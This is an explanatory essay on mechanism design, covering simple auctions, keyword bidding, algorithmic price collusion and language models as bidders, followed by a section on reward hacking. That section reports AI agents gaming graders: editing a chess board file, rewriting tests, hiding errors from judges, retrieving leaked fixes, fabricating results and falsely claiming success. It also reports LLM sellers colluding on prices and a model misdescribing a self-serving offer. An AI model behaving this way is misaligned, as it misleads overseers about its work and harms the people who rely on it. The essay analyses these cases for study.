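Suppose Mia, Noah and Olga each have priority at a different school and would prefer either of the other two. Mia likes Noah's school best and Olga's second. Someone has to reveal a preference first, so suppose Mia does. If she honestly names Noah's school, Noah and Olga may swap with each other, leaving her with her own school, her last choice. If she names Olga's school instead, she may get it. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. Noah or Olga would face the same problem if they went first.

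*Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (Li, 2021) lists proofs that deferred acceptance can be made obviously strategy-proof only when schools' priorities are sufficiently alike, and that no efficient auction of several goods can be made obviously strategy-proof. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* (Pycia and Troyan, 2016) shows that without payments, random priority is the only obviously strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats everyone alike. A district that wants to give siblings priority, or a clearinghouse that needs stable matchings, may therefore have to accept a rule that some people will misplay.

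Designers can still make such a rule easier to play. In an experiment by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov, people played deferred acceptance better when they applied step by step than when they submitted a ranked list. Li notes that the theories of simplicity available in 2021 did not explain this result, so a rule that fails every formal test of simplicity may still be easier to play than another.

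### When confusion helps the designer

*Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (Li and Dworczak, 2024) raises a different objection. A designer who uses a complex rule can no longer predict what people will do, but she may still get a better result than a simple rule would give, however they behave.

One of their examples, with the amounts scaled up, is a platform that earns $10 whenever two traders exchange an asset. The asset is worth $0 or $20 to trader A and $10 or $30 to trader B, and either may be the seller. The buyer pays the platform's fee on top of the price. Under the most profitable obviously strategy-proof rule, the platform first asks A whether she will sell at $0, and if she refuses, asks B whether he will sell at $10. When A's value is $20 and B's is $30, both refuse and no trade happens. This has a 40% chance of happening, so the platform earns $6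 on average.

The platform can avoid losing that trade by adding a third step, asking A whether she will sell at $20. This confuses A if the asset is worth nothing to her. If she refuses the first offer, she might later sell at $20, but she might instead have to buy from B at a total cost of $20. Whichever she chooses, somebody trades and the platform earns its $10, while A bears the loss from any mistake.

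This objection is strongest when the designer's interests differ from the participants', but it can also apply to a benevolent designer. Li and Dworczak describe a vote between three alternatives in which the designer wants to help whichever of two voters ends up worse off. The best obviously strategy-proof rule lets one voter decide, but a more complex rule that gives both some influence does better. For the sale of a single item, however, they show that no complex rule is guaranteed to earn more than the best simple one.

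### Reasons that do not rest on human limits

Many arguments for simplicity depend on people's limitations. Simple rules prevent mistakes, save effort, protect those who strategise badly and make behaviour easier to predict. These arguments would be much weaker if every participant could check every possible case without error, as some programs might. Other arguments would still apply, because even a perfect reasoner may not know whether the designer will follow the rules.

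Vickrey worried that the seller in a second-price sealed-bid auction might invent a bid just below the highest. A bidder who suspects this has to treat the auction as one in which she pays her own bid, so bidding honestly is no longer best for her. In an ascending auction, she should still stay in until the price reaches her value, even if some rivals are fake. Li proved that, more generally, if a designer can make each participant only promises whose violation that participant could detect from what she sees, the outcomes the designer can achieve are exactly those that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can produce.

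An ascending auction may also give the seller less reason to cheat. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2017) studies a seller who will break the rules whenever doing so is profitable and no single bidder can notice. Among the revenue-maximising auctions it covers, where only winners pay, the ascending auction is the only strategy-proof one that such a seller will run honestly. With sealed bids, he can see a bid of $40 and safely invent one of $39. In an ascending auction, he does not know when the last bidder will quit, so he risks losing the sale if he pushes the price up.

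Simple rules also make a designer's honest errors easier to catch. Before its algorithm was redesigned in the 1990s, the NRMP told students that ranking honestly was best for them, and Google once made a similar claim about its advertising auction. Both claims were false, apparently by mistake. Checking them required analysing how the outcome depended on everyone's reports, whereas a partial description is enough to check an obviously strategy-proof rule.

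Finally, under obviously strategy-proof rules, no group of participants can deviate together in a way that makes every member better off. If a group could, the first member to depart from honest play would do better than she might have done by staying honest, which the definition rules out. Some other mechanisms, including top trading cycles, offer the same protection. But it covers only what happens inside the mechanism, so a bidder can still secretly pay a rival to quit early and leave them both better off.

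## Markets whose participants are programs: from advertising auctions to language models

Companies have let software bid and set prices for them since the late 1990s. A bidding program can check its rivals' bids every few minutes, day and night, and easily change its own. It can therefore exploit a weakness in the rules more thoroughly than a person would, much as Ünver's genetic algorithms manipulated the London matching rule more than his human subjects did. Language models now take part in these markets too, and because they read the rules in plain language, as people do, they can also misunderstand them.

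### Keyword auctions and price cycles

In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and acquired by Yahoo!, began to auction the advertising links next to search results. Advertisers bid for a keyword, and the highest bidder's link went at the top. Each advertiser paid its own bid each time someone clicked its link, and could change that bid at any time.

*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why the bids never settled. Suppose a click is worth $0.80 to one advertiser and $0.60 to another, and the minimum bid is $0.05. When the second advertiser bids $0.60, the first takes the top position with $0.61. The second cannot profitably bid higher, so it drops to $0.05, which still buys the lower position. The first then drops to $0.06, which is enough to stay on top. The two outbid each other a cent at a time until the first is back at $0.61, and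 the cycle repeats.

Overture offered a program that adjusted an advertiser's bids automatically. It raised the bid in one-cent steps, up to a maximum the advertiser had chosen, and cut it whenever a lower bid would keep the same position. When two advertisers used such programs, a graph of the top bids looked like the teeth of a saw. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords in bids from June 2002 to June 2003 in 1,000 of Overture's top markets.

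The advertiser that valued the top position most held it only about half the time. Overture probably lost revenue too. With a single slot and the values above, the price averages about 33 cents if it stays at each step for the same length of time, whereas a second-price auction with honest bids would bring in 60 cents. Real keywords had more slots and more bidders, so Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from honest bids under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Keywords with at least ten bidders would have brought in about 7% more, but the average keyword would have brought in a third less. They give more weight to the busy keywords because competition was growing. Their estimates are also on the low side, because they used each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value, and the true value may have been higher.

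An advertiser could also profit from having a faster program than its rivals. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) gives an example with two slots and three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. Only the $10 advertiser has a fast program. If the $2 advertiser bids $2, the $4 advertiser can get the second slot for $2.01. Bidding more would only raise its price, because the program would immediately outbid it. The search engine therefore earns about $2 per click, and would earn no more even if the top two advertisers valued clicks at $100.

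### The generalised second-price auction

In February 2002 Google introduced a rule under which each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one position below. The top advertiser no longer gains by trimming its bid to a cent above the next one, since it already pays that price. Overture soon adopted the rule too. Economists call this format the generalised second-price auction, and in 2005 it brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue.

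Google cited Vickrey in its advertising material and credited the auction to "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". With one slot the rule is Vickrey's, but with several slots honest bidding may not be best. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, the three advertisers again value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The first slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. The table compares what the $10 advertiser earns by bidding honestly and by bidding $3 when the other two bid honestly, both in Google's auction and under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

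| Rule | Bid | Slot | Payment per hour | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised second-price | $10 | First | $800 | $1,200 |
| Generalised second-price | $3 | Second | $398 | $1,592 |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | $10 | First | $402 | $1,598 |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | $3 | Second | $398 | $1,592 |

Under Google's rule, the honest bid doubles the price of a click and wins only one extra click an hour. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism instead charges the advertiser for the losses its presence causes the others. If it takes the first slot, the $4 advertiser loses one click, worth $4, and the $2 advertiser loses 199 clicks, worth $398. It would owe the same $398 for the second slot, so the extra click costs it only $4 and bidding honestly is its best strategy.

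Edelman and colleagues suggest several reasons why the search engines did not switch to Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. The payments are hard to explain to advertisers, and advertisers used to bidding below their values might keep doing so while the new formula charged them less. They also proved that the existing rule earns the search engine at least as much as honest bids under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves would, provided bids settle at a point where no advertiser would rather have the position above its own at the price paid there.

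In 2005 it was unclear whether bids settled. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten keywords about every seven minutes for twelve days. On both Google and Yahoo!, the median stay at the top was 14 minutes. They could not see the bids, so the changes may have had technical causes, but the value of a click is unlikely to have changed that often.

Still, the search engines replaced a bad auction rule within five years, while the doctors' match took decades to reach its present form. Edelman and colleagues attribute the difference partly to competition between search engines and the low cost of trying new rules.

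### Bidders that do not maximise profit

Vickrey's proof assumes that a bidder wants as much profit as possible and can treat each auction separately. Many advertisers now give a bidding program a budget or a target return and tell it to buy as much value as it can within that limit. The proof does not cover such a program, even in a true second-price auction for a single slot.

Suppose a program has a budget of $8 and every click is worth $10. The highest rival bid is $8 in the first auction and $2 in each of the next four. If the program bids its true value of $10, it spends its whole budget on the first click. If it bids $5 every time, it loses the first auction and wins the other four.

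A return target can have the opposite effect. Suppose a program must get at least a dollar of value for every dollar it spends. One click is worth $10 to its advertiser, and the highest rival bid is $4. Another is worth $5, and a rival bids its true value of $9. A profit-maximising bidder would bid honestly, win only the first click and earn $6. The program can instead double both bids and buy $15 of value for $13, which meets its target. The second click then goes to the advertiser that values it less.

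The advertiser also has a reason to mislead its own program. An advertiser that wants profit should be willing to pay up to a dollar for each dollar of value. If it states that target honestly, the program buys both clicks and the profit is only $2. If it claims to need two dollars of value for every dollar spent, the program buys only the first click and the profit rises to $6. The auction rule is the same in both cases, but the guarantee of honesty fails because the bidder's objective differs from the one in the proof.

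### The speed race on stock exchanges

Many stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. This rewards speed even when it benefits nobody else. Suppose a trader is offering to sell a share at $100.01 when public news raises its value to $100.11. She sends a message to cancel her offer, while ten other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If all eleven are equally fast, her message has only a one in eleven chance of arriving first, and otherwise she loses ten cents. She has to recover these losses by offering all her customers worse prices. Each firm would gain from a faster connection, but if they all buy one, her chances are the same as before.

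In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing this system with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange treats all orders that arrive within the same short interval as simultaneous and matches them together. The trader has until the end of the interval to withdraw her offer. If she is too late, the ten firms have to compete on price, which pushes the price towards $100.11. A tiny advantage in speed matters only when news arrives just before an interval ends.

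Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, take this case as evidence that well-behaved agents are not enough if the market's rules reward bad behaviour. A firm that refused to race would have lost money to those that did. They acknowledge that batch auctions have a drawback, because prices no longer adjust continuously.

### Collusion without agreement

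Programs that set prices can keep them high without exchanging messages. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day when both charge a high price and $50 when both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $180 and the other earns $20. On any single day, the low price is more profitable whatever the other shop does. But suppose each shop responds to a price cut with two days of low prices. A shop that cuts its price then earns 180 + 50 + 50 = $280 over three days, compared with $300 if it had kept its price high. The threat works like NorthCoast's retaliation in the spectrum auction.

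In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a running estimate of how profitable each price was in each situation, usually charged the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried another. The sellers could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, a temporary price war followed, and then prices gradually rose again.

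Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that sellers run by language models also reached high prices without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on the prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which language models with a memory of earlier rounds ran firms selling several goods. The firms divided the market by specialising, although they could not communicate directly.

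Economists disagree about what the Q-learning results mean. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review work suggesting that the programs keep prices high because they explore too little. A program might first try a low price during a price war, earn little, and lower its estimate of the profit from that price so much that it rarely tries it again. Prices then stay high even if a cut would now be profitable. In support of this view, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found that forcing the programs to explore more brought prices closer to the competitive level.

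Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the remedies differ. A regulator could weaken a threat of retaliation by making it harder for sellers to observe each other's prices, whereas fixing a learning failure requires changing the programs. The distinction also affects how well theory can predict what trained programs will do, since equilibrium analysis assumes that each participant is already doing the best it can. Besides simulations, Hadfield and Koh point to field evidence from Germany, where petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

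### Language models as bidders

A designer can explain a market's rules to language models, so they do not need thousands of rounds to learn them. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether models told the rules bid honestly when that is their best strategy. Three bidders competed for an item, and each knew only its own value, a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. They played either a sealed-bid second-price auction or an ascending auction, which Li showed to be obviously strategy-proof. The table shows, for four older models, how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

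| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Every model did better in the ascending auction than with sealed bids, as people do. The short plans that the models wrote before bidding suggest why. The most common plan was to bid a little below the item's value to leave room for profit, which makes sense only when the winner pays her own bid. GPT-4o did this under every payment rule, bidding on average 82% of its value when the winner paid her own bid and 88% when the winner paid the second-highest or third-highest bid, although in theory a bidder should bid above her value in the third-highest case.

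Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed-bid format and changed only the instructions. The average error was $3.20 with the standard instructions. It fell to $1.29 when the instructions explained what happens if the bid wins and if it loses, and to $1.95 when they explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. Asking the models to predict their rivals' behaviour made the bids worse. These comparisons are less certain than the results in the table, because the researchers tried twenty changes, and the two improvements narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance after correcting for that number.

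A model's written plan was a poor guide to whether a change had improved its bids. Bids improved after the second explanation, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. When the instructions asked for reasoning about the worst case, the share of plans that mentioned it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not clearly improve.

A short explanation also helped in school choice. Under deferred acceptance, the older models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, but only 0.2% when the instructions explained that a rejected application simply goes to another school.

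More capable models hardly needed such help. In the sealed-bid auction, the bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their true values by only $0.03 on average, and the models often included a proof in their plans that honest bidding is best. But two of them were misled when the instructions described the winner's payment in an unusual way, as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. In many of its plans, Sonnet correctly worked out the best bid for a different auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. With three bidders, that bid is two-thirds of her value. The two GPT models were unaffected.

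### When more information reduces the gains from trade

People have begun to let language models bargain for them. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which about seventy people had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. A buyer's agent needs the highest price its owner would pay, but a seller's agent could use that number to demand more.

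*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tests how disclosing such information affects ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. The rule paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

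Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only the rankings, but 64.1% when they had exact information. With Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. The agents usually still formed the right pairs, but then failed to agree on a price. With exact information, sellers asked for more above their costs under every model, and buyers bid further below their values under all but one. Suppose an item costs a seller $40 and is worth $100 to a buyer. A seller who knows the buyer's value might ask for $85, while a buyer who knows the seller's cost might offer only $55, so they don't trade and lose a $60 gain.

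These agents may have understood the rules correctly. Under a midpoint rule, as in Myerson's bargaining example, a seller who asks for more gets a better price if the trade goes through. Quoting an honest price was not the best strategy, and agents with exact information could see how much they might gain by quoting a different one.

In another experiment, two agents exchanged goods through messages, and the effect of knowing more about each other depended on the model. When agents learned each other's exact values as well as which good the other preferred, the total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own share but reduced the total. Sonnet had been missing good trades, and the extra information helped it find them. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good trades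 were harder to find, and knowing the exact values helped nine of the ten models.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the agents' exact values to a mediator, which proposed the trade with the largest total gain. The trade went ahead only if both agents accepted. The total gains came close to the maximum, but the researchers supplied the values themselves, so the experiment does not show whether the agents would have reported them honestly. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because in one negotiation GPT-5.1 described its counteroffer as "more balanced" when the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%.

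### Human failings and model failings

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares five models with people in seven types of auction. The table covers six of these auction types and gives the average error as a percentage of the average bid that theory recommends. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of that value.

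| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, related private values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Ascending, related private values | 3.5% | 0.8% | No bids |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |

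The human figures are reconstructed from published summaries, so their ranking of the auctions is more reliable than the exact percentages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do, and did better in ascending auctions wherever there was enough data. A designer could therefore use such models as a cheap first test of which rule people will find harder.

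The models were less useful for predicting the direction of people's mistakes. In a second-price auction with private values, people who don't bid their true value bid too high about 92% of the time, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's errors were too low. A seller who used GPT-4o to predict revenue would expect bidders' mistakes to lower prices, but people's mistakes raise them. Of the five models, only Claude 3.5 Haiku usually erred by bidding too high, as people do.

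GPT-5 mini made almost no errors with private values, but in the ascending auction it output the best strategy without going through the price steps, so it recorded no bids. Breaking a decision into small steps helps people and older models, but a model that has already computed the answer may not follow the steps.

All five models made a costly mistake that people also make, the winner's curse, in which a bidder wins because she overestimated the item's value. Even GPT-5 mini was far from the recommended bids in common-value auctions. In these auctions, a bidder has to work out what winning would tell her about other people's estimates, whereas in a private-value auction she already knows what the item is worth to her. GPT-5 mini dates from August 2025, and later models may do better.

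Models' mistakes are also more alike than people's. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, about 40% of the older models' plans matched, word for word, another plan the same model wrote for the same value. When people misread a rule, some bid too high, others too low and many honestly. If a rule's wording misleads a model, every bidder that uses the model may make the same mistake, and a market full of such bidders has few others to correct the price.

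## Reward hacking as an incentive problem, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game, rewarding it for the points it scored. The developers expected the boat to collect points by racing around the course, but the agent learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call such mistakes in reward design "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Economists had long studied a similar problem among people, in which an employer pays for results that only partly capture what she wants.

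### From accidental to deliberate shortcuts

Other early agents found similar loopholes by trial and error. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball, so a human observer thought it had grabbed the ball.

Later models could also plan reward hacks. In 2025 Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 won no games by normal play, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that the earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

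Wang and colleagues classify reward hacks by what the agent exploits. The table gives an example of each kind.

| What the agent exploits | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features that raise the score | Models mention goblins because the grader prefers answers that do |
| A grader that checks only the final answer | A coding agent looks up a published fix instead of working one out |
| Weaknesses of a judge | An agent conceals its errors from the AI model that grades it |
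| Files, tests and tools around the task | An agent rewrites the tests that are supposed to check its code |

Rogero's goblin example is a real case, taken from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. The habit of mentioning them spread further when OpenAI trained new models on the old ones' answers.

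### How often recent models hack

One way to measure reward hacking is to give a model coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating. Anthropic reports such tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of these cards, and those for Claude Opus 4.7 come from the technology site All Things How.

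| Model | Impossible task | Hacking rate | Rate when told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coding | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer | 24% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling a model not to hack usually helped, but Opus 4.6 hacked the computer tasks more often after this instruction. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also had mixed results in 2025. In a test Rogero cites, the hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, but 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

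Models also hack tasks that they could solve honestly. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. According to Rogero, the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the leaked answers from a similar test and found that nearly every model still looked for them. The models searched the project's history for the fix, then its underlying database, and then the rest of the computer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that they learned the habit in training environments where the answers did leak.

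Hacking can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. On METR's standard test setup, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. In some cases, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

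Studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did and a third that found the opposite. Of the first two, one found an exception for OpenAI's GPT models and the other for Claude models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, but finds no clear trend with capability. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking computers that were not part of the task. AISI suggests that how developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats.

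Results from December 2026 fit this explanation. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a rate of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

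OpenAI had changed how it grades models in training. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement may be real, but METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to evade detection.

Reward hacking also affects ordinary users. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken checks, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases, according to Rogero.

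### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying someone for one task can draw effort away from another. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time preparing pupils for the test and less on creative problem solving, which the school also values but can't easily measure.

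Suppose she has four days to divide between the two activities. The first day she spends on either one benefits the pupils by 10 points, the second by 8, the third by 6 and the fourth by 4. She values each point of benefit to her pupils at $1. The school can pay her a bonus for each point that comes from test preparation. The last three columns show the value she places on the pupils' benefit plus any bonus.

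| Days on test preparation and on problem solving | Benefit from test preparation | Total benefit | Her payoff, no bonus | Her payoff, $1 bonus | Her payoff, $2 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 18 | 36 | $36 | $54 | $72 |
| 3 and 1 | 24 | 34 | $34 | $58 | $82 |
| 4 and 0 | 28 | 28 | $28 | $56 | $84 |

With no bonus, the teacher divides her four days equally, which is best for the pupils. A $1 bonus leads her to spend three days on test preparation, and a $2 bonus leads her to spend all four. The measured result rises from 18 to 24 to 28, while the total benefit falls from 36 to 34 to 28. The school does best by paying her a fixed salary.

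This advice assumes the teacher cares about her pupils. If she cared only about money, she might do very little for a fixed salary, and the school would have to weigh the extra effort a bonus produces against the effort it diverts. For an AI agent, the counterpart of her concern is whatever useful behaviour the model learned in earlier training.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same reasoning to a self-driving car. A developer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers. If she rewards speed as strongly as she can, the car may make less room for them. She may do better with a weaker reward for speed, or none at all. Developers of coding agents face a similar problem, because it is easier to check automatically whether code passes tests than whether it is clear, secure and honestly produced.

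### Contracts with gaps

An employment contract can't specify what to do in every situation. The parties may not foresee a situation, may find it too expensive to cover, or may be unable to prove to a court that it occurred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give these reasons and argue that a reward function is incomplete for similar ones.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learns to do this in an empty room, but later someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract paid her only for carrying boxes would still walk around the vase. Law and social norms add unwritten terms to her contract, so she knows that if she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

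A developer could penalize a box-moving robot for breaking vases, or for changing anything in the room other than the position of the boxes. But if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, the robot should perhaps break the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that anyone can write down all the relevant values in advance. They conjecture that a reliable solution will require AI systems, like people, to consult human norms and institutions when a reward function leaves a gap.

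Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms, which makes this proposal easier to try than in 2018. But that training doesn't ensure that they follow the norms. Rogero notes that models sometimes cheat despite an instruction not to, even when their written reasoning refers to the instruction. Norms fill the gaps in human contracts partly because people know them, but also because people expect to suffer if they break them. A model faces no such consequence if the grader doesn't detect the violation.

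### When the designer does not know what the agent can do

OpenAI's developers did not know that circling was possible. Gabriel Carroll studied this kind of ignorance in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015). In his model, an employer knows some of the actions a worker can take but suspects there may be others. She judges each contract by the worst result it could produce, whatever those other actions are.

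Suppose a contractor knows a method that produces work worth $100 to her client and costs her $16. The client offers her 40% of the value, which leaves her with $24 after costs. She will prefer another method only if it also leaves her with at least $24. Her 40% share must then be at least $24, so the work must be worth at least $60, and the client keeps at least $36. The client can be sure of this without knowing anything about the other method.

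Suppose he instead pays a flat $40 for any work worth at least $50. If she uses the method he knows about, both earn the same as before. But if she finds a free way to produce work worth exactly $50, she earns $40 and he keeps only $10. Carroll proved that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output, 40% in this example.

Many graders for coding agents work like the flat payment, because they give full credit to any work that passes. Carroll's result suggests that a developer should prefer a reward that rises steadily with the value of the work. But his guarantee holds only if the employer can observe that value. In the boat race, a reward that rose steadily with points did not prevent reward hacking, because points were a poor measure of how well the agent raced.

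If a developer could measure the true value of an agent's work, she could offer an even stronger guarantee. She could set the agent's reward equal to that full value and still keep all of the value herself, because giving a higher score costs her no money. In the example, any method the agent preferred would then produce at least $84. Economists call the human version of this idea "selling the firm to the agent", in which the worker pays a fixed sum and keeps everything she produces.

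Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a system that labels photographs on a social network should also be rewarded based on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. An offensive label might harm all three, even if the original reward didn't account for it. But all three are still proxies, and one label would rarely have a measurable effect on any of them.

### A proof that some distortion is inevitable

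*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses the economics of multiple tasks to argue that no developer can eliminate reward hacking. It assumes that work has several qualities, that the grader covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the grader and has limited effort to divide among the qualities. It also assumes that effort has diminishing returns for each quality.

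The developer gives quality *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, and the grader gives each measured quality a weight *r*ᵢ. The agent behaves as if it gave a measured quality the weight λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ, and an unmeasured one the weight (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the grader, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. For the teacher with a $1 bonus, λ is one half and all the *w*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ equal 1, so she gives test preparation twice the weight of problem solving.

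Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, and its work is worth less than it could be. This happens because the agent gives those qualities the least weight relative to what the developer wants. If it put more effort into one of them than the developer would choose, it would also do so for every other quality, which would take more effort than it has.

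The proof does not establish how large the loss is. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the grader gives the measured quality its correct weight. The agent's work then loses about 0.1% of its best possible value if λ is 0.1, 5% if λ is 0.5, and 23% if λ is 0.9. Some distortion may be inevitable, but a developer can make it very small.

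The result also depends on the grader giving some qualities no weight. Wang and Huang argue that a grader with a single overall score can't avoid this, however sophisticated it is, because one number conveys only one dimension of quality. But in their own model, the total value of the work is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with that number would do exactly what the developer wanted. The difficulty is making the score reflect every quality, and the number of scores doesn't matter.

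Their second theorem concerns agents that use many tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that an agent might combine. If every pair needs checking, 10 tools give 10 + 45 = 55 things to check, and 100 tools give 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. A developer who runs three checks per tool covers 55% of them with 10 tools and 6% with 100. Unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero.

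Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets steadily worse as agents gain tools, but this does not follow from their model. With square-root returns, equal weights and λ at one half, the loss is 4.8% with 10 tools and 2.4% with 100, because a grader that covers almost nothing has little influence on how the agent divides its effort. With no grader at all, the agent would follow the developer's weights exactly, like the teacher on a fixed salary. Reward hacking could still get worse with more tools if the grader's few measures came to dominate the agent's behaviour, but that would require a further assumption.

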